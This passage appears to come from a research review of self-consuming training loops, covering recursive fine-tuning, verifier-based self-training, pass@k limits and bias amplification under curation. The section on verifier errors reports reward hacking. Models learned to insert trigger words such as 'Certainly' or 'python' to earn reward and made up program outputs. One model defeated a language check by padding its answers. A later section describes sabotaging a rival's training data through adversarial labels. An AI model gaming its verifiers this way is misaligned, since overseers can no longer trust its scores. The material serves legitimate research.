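Guo and colleagues used two language models with 7 billion parameters, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and began with 50,000 passages of ordinary text. In each of ten generations, the current model wrote 50,000 new passages. Depending on the version of the experiment, the next model trained on all of them, a random 70 per cent, or the best 70 per cent. Fine-tuning always started from the same base model, so changes could pass from one generation to the next only through the text. They ran each version five times.

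For the quality filter, a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, scored the passages on three tasks. It checked whether a passage contained the answers to questions about it, whether its statements were consistent, and whether a summary preserved its meaning.

The main measure was systematic structure, which is how closely similarity in meaning corresponds to similarity in grammar. "Anna sent a letter to Tom" and "The clerk sent a form to the bank" have the same arrangement of roles and the same grammar, so a text full of such pairs scores high. The table gives the results for LLaMA-2-7B.

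| Generation | No filter | Random 70% | Top 70% by task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

The random filter made no detectable difference, so discarding text does not help in itself. With the quality filter, structure stayed above its starting level. In a separate test, the models translated unfamiliar sentences into logical notation. Accuracy fell from 34 to 21 per cent without a filter and rose to 41 per cent with the quality filter. Mistral-7B gave similar results for structure, scoring 0.34 without a filter and 0.47 with the quality filter in the tenth generation.

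The filtered text was more regular than human-written collections, which averaged 0.43, so its rise above the starting score isn't necessarily an improvement. Structure had also begun to decline by the tenth generation, and ten generations are too few to tell whether it would level off or keep falling.

Guo and colleagues had predicted that structure would rise and then fall in the unfiltered loop. They based this on Kirby's experiments, in which invented languages became regular but ambiguous when people only copied them. A simpler explanation for the early rise is that human text is messy and became more regular over the first few generations. To test this, the researchers started another loop with artificial text that was already highly regular. Structure still rose from 0.52 to 0.54 before falling to 0.33. This is only weak evidence against the simpler explanation because the rise was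 so small.

The quality filter also preserved variety, unlike cherry-picking in the image loops. The vocabulary shrank from about 28,400 words to 14,200 without the filter, but only to 22,800 with it. This is probably because cherry-picking favours typical pictures, while the text filter favours passages with some definite information that questions can be asked about. The filter's leniency may also have helped, since it kept 70 per cent of the passages. Nobody has separated these two explanations in this experiment.

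### Which sentences disappear first

Guo and colleagues tracked 50 types of English sentence construction in the unfiltered loop. By the tenth generation, the rarest quarter had kept 32 per cent of its variety and the most common quarter 88 per cent. The software that identified constructions made more mistakes with rare ones, but correcting for this would raise the rarest quarter's figure only to about 39 per cent.

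| Kind of construction | Example | Average last generation with over half its original variety |
|---|---|---|
| Basic sentences | The dog chased the ball | 8.7 |
| Passives and comparatives | The ball is bigger than the dog | 6.1 |
| Emphasis and topic | It was the dog that chased it | 4.2 |
| Rhetorical questions and similar devices | Who would have guessed? | 3.1 |

Guo and colleagues argue that the loop first loses constructions whose use depends on context or a speaker's purpose. But these constructions are also rare, and frequency alone strongly predicted survival, with a correlation of 0.73. Comparing equally rare constructions would show whether this dependence also matters.

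Drift seems too slow to explain losses on this scale. Suppose that one passage in 200 contains a certain construction, or 250 passages per generation. Chance would typically move that number up or down by about 16 per generation, so it would rarely halve it within four generations. The way the models generated text is a more likely cause. Guo and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8 and excluded the least likely words, and both choices reduce rare forms in every generation. When they lowered the temperature to 0.5, structure and variety fell further. The quality filter therefore mainly had to counteract a bias in how the models generated text.

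Irregular verb forms also became less common, by 43 per cent over ten generations without a filter and by 15 per cent with the quality filter. By the third generation, "wringed" had replaced "wrung", and a few passages in the tenth contained "goed". German and Turkish also became more regular. The English result is surprising because every generation restarted from a base model that had learned "went" from a very large amount of human text. It is among the findings that most need independent replication.

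### What the quality filter adds

The size of these effects is uncertain because each condition had only five runs. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their nominal 95 per cent confidence intervals would contain the true value only about 81 to 83 per cent of the time. They measured sentence structure only in English, and both models are small by current standards.

The paper also contains some slips. One of its measures of structural variety has different values in two appendices, and it credits Shumailov and colleagues with an argument about human language that their *Nature* paper doesn't make. It also treats a flatter curve of word frequencies as a sign of lost variety, although a flatter curve normally means words occur more evenly. The shrinking vocabulary is better evidence of that loss. These slips don't overturn the comparison between the filters, where the difference was large and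 appeared with both models.

The explanation for that difference is less certain. Guo and colleagues say the quality filter supplies "communicative pressure", as would a partner who has to understand an invented language. But the experiment had no such partner, and the scorer had almost twice as many parameters as the generator. The scorer also stayed the same throughout, so it could have brought knowledge of ordinary human text back into the loop each time it rejected 15,000 passages. The filters used by Feng and co-authors and by Yi and colleagues took outside information more directly, from human-written summaries.

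Guo and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the test with Flan-T5-XL, a Google model from a different family. Structure ended at 0.47, almost the same as with the first scorer. Since Flan-T5-XL has only about 3 billion parameters, a scorer evidently doesn't have to be larger than the generator. But Google had trained it on many tasks with human-made answers, including question answering and summarization, so it too could supply outside information.

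*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (Alemohammad, Humayun and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes closed loops, whose only information about the world comes from a fixed set of real data, from loops that receive new information, for example from a verifier. By that definition, Guo and colleagues' filtered loop is open, even though no new human text enters it. The random filter shows that selection made the difference, but not whether the scorer helped by rewarding clear communication or by having more information about human writing. Using the base model as the scorer could separate these explanations, as could having the larger model score the same passages for something unrelated to communication, such as spelling.

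## Experiments with checkable answers: gains, ceilings and verifier errors

Judging an article or a story requires a proxy for quality, but a verifier can compare a sum with the known answer or run a program to see whether it works. Developers use such checks to choose which of a model's own attempts at mathematics and programming problems to train it on. Experiments with this kind of training show what selection achieves when the checks are mostly right, and what happens when they aren't.

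### From a verdict to training data

The simplest method is self-training. A model attempts each problem several times, a verifier discards the attempts that fail, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the rest. The fine-tuned model then attempts the problems again.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also learns from the failures. The verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Training makes an attempt more or less likely according to how it compares with the model's other attempts at the same problem. GRPO, a common version, calculates

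advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one attempt in four passes, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58, so the successful attempt becomes more likely. If all four pass or all four fail, the model learns nothing from that problem. Selection in the Price equation stops for the same reason when all the variants are equally good.

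### Checking is often easier than producing

These methods work without a teacher because recognising a right answer is often easier than finding one. Anyone can check a finished sudoku by looking for repeated numbers, but solving the puzzle may take a long search. If a model is better at checking than at answering, it can act as its own verifier.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much models gain from this difference. Each model answered every question 128 times and rated its own answers, and the researchers discarded those with low ratings. They define the generation-verification gap as

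gap = accuracy of the kept answers − accuracy of all the answers

If filtering raises accuracy from 40 to 60 per cent, the gap is 20 points. For a single question, this gap is the selection term of the Price equation, with correctness as the trait. The next model improves by at least the gap minus any accuracy it loses in learning to reproduce the kept answers. That loss corresponds to the equation's copying term.

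The gap varied greatly between tasks. On trivia questions it was below one point for every model in the main comparison, presumably because a model that hasn't learned a fact can't recognise it either. On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models gained, although checking a sudoku is easy in principle. Song and colleagues suggest that training data contains many examples of people checking mathematics but few of people checking sudoku. Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8 per cent of the puzzles, but about 26 per cent of the solutions it kept were right.

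They also paired different models as generator and verifier. The gap grew with the verifier's ability and shrank with the generator's, because a better generator makes errors that are harder to detect. Combining different checks helped. With one small model, two kinds of check raised accuracy by 5.3 and 2.8 points when used separately, and by 7.7 points when an answer had to pass both.

When models repeatedly trained on the answers they had kept, the gap almost disappeared within two or three rounds, about as fast in large models as in small ones. This early halt is unsurprising in a loop that receives no outside information. In two of the models, part of the first round's improvement came only from learning to write answers in the format the test required.

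### Rare solutions become common

An external verifier supplies outside information, but only about answers the model produces. It may therefore make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, without enabling it to solve new ones.

Researchers separate these possibilities with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of two problems on each attempt, and training raises the first chance to 60 per cent but lowers the second to zero. Pass@1 rises from 5 to 30 per cent. Pass@64 falls from 96 to 50 per cent, because the original model would nearly always solve each problem within 64 attempts, while the trained model never solves the second. The trained model is better for someone who wants one answer, but it can solve fewer problems.

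In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In mathematics, programming and questions about images, the trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version after 128 attempts.

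A model that makes many attempts has many chances to guess the right number, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school-level problems the models had solved. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

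Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes successful lines of reasoning more likely but doesn't create new ones. The trained models' solutions were already among those the original models could plausibly produce. By contrast, training on a stronger model's solutions extended what a model could solve, since it brought in solutions from outside the loop.

Coverage may shrink because rare solutions seldom earn a reward. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts and training allows eight attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 4 per cent. Training therefore usually doesn't reinforce the solution, and training on other problems can make it even rarer.

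Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, looked for the same effect in a setting where no stronger model could supply the answers. A model with 4 billion parameters saw two examples of a text transformation, such as turning a full name into initials, and had to write a short program to perform it. An exact interpreter checked each program on further examples. In each of two rounds, the model trained on its own correct programs.

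Averaged over four training runs, pass@8 on the easier tasks rose by 7.2 points in the first round and 1.9 in the second. On the harder tasks it rose by 5.1 and then 2.8 points. In one run, gains on the harder tasks had seemed to accelerate, but the acceleration disappeared when Strozzi held the test conditions fixed and averaged over all four runs. The table gives the results of a single run.

| Model | Attempts | Easier tasks solved | Harder tasks solved |
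|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 8 | 46.0% | 38.0% |
| After two rounds | 8 | 53.0% | 46.0% |
| Before self-training | 64 | 68.0% | 57.5% |
| After two rounds | 64 | 61.5% | 52.5% |

The starting model overtook the trained one at 64 attempts in all four runs, on both sets of tasks. Meanwhile, the average number of different correct programs collected per solved task rose from 2.8 to 4.1. The training data became more varied while the model's coverage narrowed, so a developer can't judge either from the other.

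Strozzi calls this amplification, and reserves "compounding" for gains that accelerate or exceed what the starting model could reach with many attempts. Two rounds with one small model can't rule out compounding in other settings. Each round also trained only on its own new programs, without keeping earlier data, and an exact verifier doesn't encourage exploration.

### Evidence that gains can build up

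The best-known reply to Yue and colleagues is ProRL, which runs reinforcement learning for much longer and on a wide range of tasks. According to Strozzi, ProRL raised pass@k at every number of attempts, and the trained model solved some problems that the original model never solved. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also claims to go beyond the original model, using a curriculum, usually a sequence of problems that get gradually harder.

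Such claims depend on showing that the original model couldn't solve a problem, which is difficult. A model that succeeds in 2 per cent of attempts has about a 52 per cent chance of failing 32 times in a row. In Strozzi's experiment, larger samples showed that the starting model solved between 5 and 38 per cent of tasks of some types that had seemed beyond it when there were only a few examples of each. This doesn't refute ProRL, but a reported solution rate of zero needs to be based on a large sample.

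In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), Wu and Raghunathan found a way to keep improving a model after ordinary reinforcement learning had stopped helping. They had a verifier comment on each attempt and the model revise its work, with a reward that depended only on the final answer. First-attempt accuracy, without any comments, rose from 36.7 to 47.7 per cent on hard problems and from 10.7 to 14.7 per cent on the hardest.

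A model that can't find the flaw in a solution may find it easily when it can also see a correct one. Wu and Raghunathan therefore had the verifier comment without seeing the correct solution, then trained it to make those comments more like the ones the same model would write after seeing it. Even when the model commented on its own work and nobody supplied worked solutions, first-attempt accuracy over both sets of problems rose from 23.7 to 29.8 per cent, compared with 31.2 per cent with the trained verifier.

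The comments change what the model tries next, so this loop relies on directed variation as well as selection. The result shows that a plateau can come from the training method rather than the model. But the gains are in first-attempt success, so they don't show whether the original model could have found the same solutions with more tries.

In a third experiment, gains built up over several rounds. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter model write complete video games from short descriptions. The verifier started each game in a game engine and accepted only those that launched without errors. In every round, the researchers retrained the original model on 111 reference games plus the latest accepted ones. They tested it on 25 tasks from four genres that were absent from training.

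| Model | Games that launch | Tasks with a working game in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Reference games only | 8.8% | 84% |
| After one round | 13.6% | 88% |
| After two rounds | 30.9% | 100% |
| After three rounds | 42.2% | 100% |

The second round brought a much larger gain than the first, which meets one of Strozzi's criteria for compounding. Two further comparisons suggest why. Adding 67 duplicates of reference games lowered the launch rate to 5.6 per cent, so extra training data alone didn't help. Replacing the first round's accepted games with the same number from a later model raised the rate from 13.6 to 22.4 per cent. Both sets had passed the same test, but the later model's games were better training material, as one would expect from a ratchet.

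The experiment is weaker evidence of new abilities. The starting model couldn't overtake a model that already solved all 25 tasks. With more attempts, it could also solve the four tasks it had missed, but it needed 25 to 35 attempts to match one by the final model. The loop therefore made rare successes common, as in the other studies, but kept doing so for three rounds.

Keeping the reference games may explain part of the contrast with Strozzi's loop, which discarded earlier data. The tasks, models and starting success rates also differed, and nobody has tested these explanations separately.

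### Models that check one another

In all these loops, the training data came from a single line of models. Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, tried to build something closer to a culture. Four different language models, each with 1 to 4 billion parameters, wrote solutions to problems. A solution counted as verified only if all three other models accepted it. The models then ranked the verified solutions for qualities such as clarity, stored the best in a shared memory, and trained on them.

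Unanimous approval works best when the checkers make different mistakes. Suppose 40 of 100 solutions are right, and each of three checkers accepts 90 per cent of the right ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. If their errors are independent, about 29 right and 2 wrong solutions pass all three. If the checkers always agree, 36 right and 18 wrong solutions pass, because the second and third checkers reject nothing that the first accepted.

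The individual models gained between 8.8 and 18.9 points on average across four tests, mostly in mathematics. They also outperformed versions that used other self-improvement methods in isolation. Performance rose steadily over the rounds. A mixed group improved faster and levelled off at a higher score than groups of similar-sized models. Zhuang then removed parts of the system one at a time.

| Version | Average accuracy |
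|---|---|
| Untrained models | 41.5% |
| Full system | 54.8% |
| Without peer verification | 37.8% |
| Without retraining | 45.5% |
| Without ranking for quality | 47.8% |
| Without shared memory | 49.6% |

Without peer verification, the models did worse than if they had never trained at all. The other parts contributed to the size of the gain, but the models needed verification to improve at all. The analogy with culture predicts this result, which also resembles that of the sorting experiment, where people kept a difficult method only when they could see whose solutions scored well.

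However, this comparison doesn't separate the effect of data quality from that of quantity. Removing the filter lets in more solutions as well as worse ones, and Zhuang didn't test a filter that rejected the same number at random. Zhuang also didn't report how much the results vary between runs. The models weren't tested with many attempts per problem, so the "cumulative" gains could be amplification in Strozzi's sense.

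### When the verifier makes mistakes

Most practical verifiers, including peer models, sometimes accept wrong answers. A test suite may miss a bug, and a judge model may score an answer highly for its tone. Earlier studies mostly added verifier errors at random and found that they slowed learning without much affecting the final result. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied systematic errors, which depend on something in the answer, so a model can learn to exploit them.

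The task was to add and subtract decimal numbers, so the researchers always knew the right answer. They built specific errors into an otherwise perfect verifier and trained two models with reinforcement learning. With a perfect verifier, accuracy rose from roughly 20 to 90 per cent.

| Error in the verifier | Result |
|---|---|
| Some verdicts are wrong at random | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
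| Rejects right answers in a common mathematical format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Slower learning |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

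Wrongful rejections did limited harm because the models could avoid them. When the verifier rejected English, one model learned to answer in Chinese. The other filled its answers with repetitive English words, which caused errors in the software that identified the language. Right answers then earned rewards again. But if a verifier rejects everything in some subject, the model can't avoid the rejections and learns nothing about that subject.

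Wrongful acceptances are more dangerous than wrongful rejections because training rewards the model for producing more of them. When the verifier accepted near misses, almost every attempt earned a reward by about the fiftieth training step. Attempts at the same problem then had equal rewards, which made their advantages zero, so learning stopped.

The two trigger words had different effects because the verifier, by rewarding a word, also selected for the way of working that went with it. With "Certainly", the model opened its answer with that word and then worked through the sum as before, mostly correctly. With "python", it wrote something that looked like a Python program and then made up its output, since it couldn't run the program. For a sum whose answer is 79.637, the made-up output was −33.054.

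Egashira and colleagues tested this explanation with a range of three-word phrases. For each phrase, they averaged the advantage that answers containing it would have had under a perfect verifier. A positive average meant that answers with the phrase tended to be better than the model's other attempts. Rewarding such a phrase usually made accuracy level off. Rewarding a phrase that was common and came with worse answers made accuracy collapse. Phrases that were rare and came with worse answers usually disappeared, because the model seldom produced them and learned to produce them even less often.

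A verifier's error rate at the start of training therefore doesn't predict the model's final accuracy. In one test, the researchers changed the verifier that accepted near misses so that it accepted only those on one side of the right answer. It accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but the model's final accuracy was worse. The model had probably learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently, whereas with the original verifier, errors in both directions had partly cancelled out.

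Using a perfect verifier for one training step in ten largely prevented accuracy from levelling off too low, but preventing collapse required using it at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

These experiments used one simple task and errors that the researchers had planted. Real verifiers can have several weaknesses at once, and these may depend on the question as well as the answer. The results show that a small, exploitable error can ruin training, but not how often this happens in practice.

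### What a wrong acceptance costs

The video-game experiment tested a simple check that developers might realistically choose, which is to open the project and see whether the engine closes normally. This check accepted 887 of 888 early games, but only 73 of those launched without errors. Training on games that had passed it left the launch rate at 8.6 per cent, about where it had started. Training on the same number of games that had passed the stricter check of launching the game raised the rate to 13.6 per cent.

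Zhou and colleagues then used programming problems with test suites to measure more exactly how much harm wrong acceptances do. They gave a 4-billion-parameter model the same number of programs each time but varied the filter's precision, the share of accepted programs that were correct.

| Correct programs in the accepted set | Gain in first-attempt accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4 points |
| 87.5% | 6.3 points |
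| 75% | 5.4 points |
| 50% | 3.6 points |
| 25% | 1.9 points |

The gain was almost proportional to precision. Errors did less harm here than in Feng and co-authors' model of random label errors, where learning fails once wrong labels outnumber right ones. This may be because programs can be wrong in many different ways, and a faulty program may still contain useful code. The training data also included reference solutions. And because the model trained on a fixed set of programs, it could not learn which errors the verifier would reward, unlike Egashira and colleagues' models.

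Rejecting correct programs had almost no effect on accuracy. Removing three quarters of the correct programs for each problem and replacing them with other correct ones changed accuracy by only 0.03 points. Replacing a quarter of the accepted programs with wrong ones lowered it by 1.6 points. A developer who trains on filtered output should therefore prefer a strict verifier, as long as enough correct programs pass for every problem.

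That advice doesn't directly apply to reinforcement learning, where the model learns to avoid whatever the verifier rejects. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model using GRPO with a verifier that wrongly rejected a quarter of correct attempts, the model's attempts during training scored 0.61 by the true standard, compared with 0.70 when the verifier was accurate. On new problems, wrongful rejections seemed to do more harm than wrongful acceptances, but the difference was too uncertain to confirm this.

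Extra attempts helped only with a good filter. Going from 8 to 32 attempts per problem added 1.6 points when programs had to pass every test, but made no clear difference when the filter instead kept programs that passed at least half the tests but not all.

Even an accurate check can measure the wrong thing. The launch check, for example, doesn't test whether a game matches its description. A separate judge, not used in training, found that games that both launched and matched their descriptions rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100 over the three rounds. The launch rate, which the filter selected for, rose proportionally more, which suggests that the share of launching games that matched their descriptions fell from about 57 to 34 per cent.

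A judge model could assess more than whether a game launches, but a model could also learn to exploit the judge. When Zhou and colleagues replaced plain coloured rectangles in some games with artwork, without changing the games' code, the benchmark's visual judge scored the art 1.8 times as high. Randomly chosen pictures raised the score as much as suitable ones.

### Blind spots

A filter's wrong acceptances are hard to count because the developer usually relies on the same filter to find errors. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) studied this problem in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, using a cascade. In a cascade, which is meant to save money, a cheap model answers every question and a stronger model checks each answer. If the stronger model rejects an answer, a teacher model, often the stronger model itself, supplies a replacement. The developer can then train the cheap model on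 these replacements so that fewer of its answers need replacing.

They define the blind spot as the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. They measured it on mathematics problems with known answers, which they hid from the verifier. With the same verifier throughout, the blind spot grew from 12 per cent for answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 55 per cent for answers from one with 14 billion. Song and colleagues had found the same tendency when they paired different generators and verifiers. A verifier that is good enough at the start of a loop may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as the model improves, although the model may also make fewer errors.

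A stronger verifier reduced the blind spot on difficult problems from 42 per cent to about 5 per cent, but it rejected 46 per cent of the answers when only 39 per cent were wrong. This strictness would be a minor drawback when filtering training data, whereas in a cascade every rejection means paying for another answer from an expensive model.

Rajput and colleagues argue that a loop of this kind will keep the errors its verifier can't see. Suppose that a model gets 40 per cent of questions wrong and that its verifier misses a quarter of those errors. The verifier catches errors on 30 per cent of the questions, which become training examples, and accepts wrong answers on the other 10 per cent. If training removes every error that the verifier can detect and changes nothing else, users will still get wrong answers to 10 per cent of their questions. In general,

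remaining error ≈ initial error rate × initial blind spot

They couldn't test this prediction on real language models, because training made the models worse with every teacher they tried. In one run, the error rate in the answers users would receive ranged from 14 to 32 per cent, while the verifier's estimate of it stayed near 3 per cent. The figures could differ in another run, but the gap is wide enough to show that a developer who sees only the verifier's estimate can miss a serious decline.

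They therefore tested the prediction on a simple simulated classifier that did improve with training. The formula predicted a remaining error of 33 per cent, but the actual figure was 25 per cent, because learning from visible errors also corrected some of the hidden ones. When the classifier also trained on its own accepted answers, the error settled at 30 per cent. So the loop retained most, but not all, of the errors that its verifier had missed.

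In the simulation, the remaining error fell from 25 to 14 per cent when four verifiers with independent blind spots checked each answer and any of them could reject it. This required four times as much checking. Checking a random 40 per cent of answers against the truth reduced the error only to 22 per cent, because most of the answers checked were ones the verifier could already judge correctly.

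## Values under curation: preferences, amplified bias and traits that filters miss

Whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on who runs them, but no comparable test settles how cautious a chatbot should be or how it should describe a disputed tax. When people select outputs for such qualities, they use their own preferences as the standard, so the loop improves the outputs only in the sense of bringing them closer to what those people like. Selecting for deference and selecting for bluntness can each produce a positive selection term in the Price equation, but deciding whether either change is an improvement requires a separate judgement.

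Social bias is partly an exception, because researchers can check whether a model exaggerates a pattern in its training data, for example by labelling a larger share of nurses as women than the data does. But the data may reflect discrimination, and a developer may reasonably want a model to depart from it.

### Bias without a curator

People may post photographs online with some of the tags written by a model, and the next model may then train on everything posted so far. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied when such a loop makes bias worse. In one example, a dataset has twice as many female nurses as female doctors, and the two can't be told apart in the pictures. A model that maximises accuracy labels every woman a nurse and is right 67 per cent of the time, but every woman it adds to the data is then labelled a nurse. Labelling a random two thirds of the women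 as nurses keeps the original proportions, though accuracy falls to 56 per cent.

Let δ be the largest difference between the bias of a model's labels and the bias of its training data. If each round adds m human labels and k model labels, Taori and Hashimoto prove that, however long the loop runs,

total change in bias ≤ δ × (m + k) / m

If people supply half the new labels, the bias can change by at most twice δ, and if they supply a fifth, by at most five times δ. The proof assumes that δ doesn't increase as the dataset grows, and that the model affects only the labels and not which photographs people take.

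In a test with small pictures, half of which showed dogs, δ was small. The share that the model labelled as dogs rose by less than one percentage point over 90 rounds, even when the model supplied 80 per cent of the new labels. A second test used photographs of activities in which about 70 per cent of the people were labelled female. The first model labelled 90 per cent as female. After 16 rounds, this share reached 97 per cent when the model supplied 80 per cent of the new labels, and 95 per cent when it supplied half. For activities with a male majority, the share labelled male rose. Most of the distortion therefore came from training the first model, and later rounds added to it.

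Language models also distort less when they sample at random. Taori and Hashimoto had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, complete sentences from the web over 13 rounds. When the model sampled from the likely words, the average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text in this test, rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. With beam search, which searches for the most probable text, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7. Beam search also lowered the share of toxic completions from 14.5 to 11.5 per cent, compared with 23 per cent in the human text. Both changes depart from the data, but few developers would want to correct the drop in toxicity.

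Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, measured gender bias in a language model with 500 million parameters. The model read professional biographies and chose between two occupations. For each of 28 occupations, the researchers compared how often it was right about men and about women, then combined the differences into one overall gap. The gap was 13.2 points after the model trained on human biographies. It rose to 19.4 points after five rounds of training on biographies that the model had completed from their first 30 tokens. In a control model that kept training on the human biographies, the gap stayed between 11 and 13 points.

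When the model instead wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the gap rose to 18.8 points in the second round and then fell back to 13.5. By then the model scored 25 per cent on a four-option general knowledge test, no better than guessing, so the gap probably shrank because the model had got worse, not because it had become fairer.

Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before ordinary measures show any damage. In the first round of the experiment with completed biographies, the gap rose by 2.7 points while the knowledge score barely moved. But the gap didn't reach 20 points until the fourth round, when the knowledge score had dropped from 42 to 34 per cent. That score fell almost as far in the control, so most of the drop came from repeated training on biographies, regardless of who wrote them.

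They also ran a version in which every round restarted from the same model, so that only the text could carry changes forward. With completed biographies, the gap rose to 17.5 points in the first round and was 17.9 in the fifth, which looks more like a single step than a steady build-up. Results for single occupations are noisy. In this version, for example, the gap for nurses was 8, 49 and then 12 points in three successive rounds.

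Ren and colleagues (2024) treated language models as learners in a transmission chain. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) reports that they showed iterated learning gradually amplifies subtle biases in the models' priors. Griffiths and Kalish's learners also amplified their prior biases when they always adopted the most probable hypothesis. But Ren and colleagues' models learned from examples in their prompts, as Guo and colleagues point out, so their weights did not change. The result shows the models' tendencies and is only indirect evidence about retraining.

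Amplification can therefore mean exaggerating the majority in the data, as the photograph models did, or exaggerating the model's own tendencies, as Ren and colleagues' models did. These two effects can conflict. In Kovač and colleagues' loops on senators' tweets, strongly partisan data became more moderate because the models pulled it towards their own position.

### How a majority becomes unanimous

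A curated model may not represent the preferences of its curators. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives the example of a public that prefers apples to oranges by 70 to 30, while a model trained on its preferences might favour apples by 90 to 10. The paper proves that the imbalance can approach 100 to 0 in certain cases, which it calls preference collapse. This can happen even if the reward model captures people's preferences perfectly, because RLHF penalises moving away from the starting model, which can pass that model's bias on to the trained one.

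Repeated curation can produce the same result from an unbiased start. Suppose a model offers apples and oranges equally often, and users who see many options choose apples over oranges by 7 to 3. By Ferbach and colleagues' formula, the odds in favour of apples are multiplied by 7/3 in every round:

| Round | Apples | Oranges |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 2 | 84% | 16% |
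| 3 | 93% | 7% |
| 5 | 99% | 1% |

The model matches public taste after one round. Every later round applies the same preference to data that already reflects it, so the minority's choice disappears even though nobody's taste has changed. A developer who wants to represent a divided public would have to stop after the first round or put oranges back into the data.

### Curators with a motive

Some curators may want to sabotage the training loop. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform, so that the rival's next model trains on them. They extend Ferbach and colleagues' theoretical model by letting a fraction of users choose according to a different reward. The generative model still converges to what honest users want if the malicious users' reward is positively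 correlated with theirs, but convergence is no longer guaranteed if the correlation is negative.

A few contrary users can slow the loop without immediately reversing it. In the earlier example, three equally common outputs have e^r values of 1, 2 and 4. If a fifth of users have the opposite ranking, with values of 4, 2 and 1, one round with many options raises the average value for honest users from 2.33 to 2.74, compared with 3.00 if there were no contrary users.

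The damage was far greater when the attackers could choose which labels to falsify. Wei and Zhang ranked the ten classes of CIFAR-10 by popularity, with aeroplanes first and trucks last. A reward model learned this ranking from pairs of pictures labelled with the user's choice, then guided the selection of 25,000 of the 50,000 pictures the generator made in each round.

| Labels for the reward model | What the generator came to produce |
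|---|---|
| All honest | More and more aeroplanes, the favourite |
| 20% reversed at random | Still a reasonable share of aeroplanes and cars, with large differences between runs |
| 20% reversed, chosen by an algorithm | Mostly horses, ships and trucks, the three least popular classes |

Both attacks used the same number of false labels. Random reversals partly cancel out, since four fifths of the labels are still correct. The algorithm instead searched for the reversals that would do most to make the reward model's scores conflict with honest users' preferences, and a reward model also generalizes from its labels to pictures that nobody labelled. The quality of the pictures didn't fall noticeably, so a developer who monitored only quality would have missed the attack.

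Adding real photographs moved the classes back towards their proportions in the original dataset, but not towards aeroplanes, because the photographs carry no information about what users like. In mathematics, by contrast, real data with correct answers pulls a model towards the same goal as an accurate verifier does.

Wei and Zhang also doubt that a platform could defend itself by discarding unusual choices. Their attack includes a penalty for being conspicuous, and a filter against outliers might remove the genuine preferences of minority groups. However, the experiment gives the attacker several advantages, including customers with the same tastes as the rival's and knowledge of what fraction of labels it can change.

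### Users whose tastes follow the model

These results assume that honest users' tastes stay fixed, but people's tastes may shift towards what they see. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that biased AI writing assistants change users' opinions. Their model adds a step to Ferbach and colleagues' loop in which users' tastes move a small part of the way towards the generator's average output after each round.

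If the generator trains only on chosen outputs, any single option can take over permanently. Once it dominates both the output and users' tastes, the two reinforce each other. Wei and colleagues call this winner lock-in, but their proof requires a very large lead. If the options share no features, the leading one must start with more than seven eighths of the output, and users' tastes must already be close to it.

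Their experiment on CIFAR-10 began with a generator whose output was much more even. When users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10 to over 95 per cent in 20 rounds, and when they initially preferred cats, cats took over instead. But tastes moved only 1 per cent of the way towards the generator's output in each round, so after 20 rounds the users' original taste still carried about 82 per cent of the weight. Fixed tastes would probably have produced much the same result. The experiment shows that the initial preference can determine the outcome, but it is weak evidence about the effect of changing tastes.

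When 90 per cent of each training set came from a balanced collection of real photographs, the outcome no longer depended on the initial preference, and all ten classes stayed close to equal shares in both runs. Wei and colleagues also prove that enough real data produces a single stable outcome. But at the strength of preference used in the experiment, their proof applies only if the synthetic share is no more than about one in ten billion. The stability at 10 per cent synthetic data is therefore an experimental finding that the proof doesn't cover.

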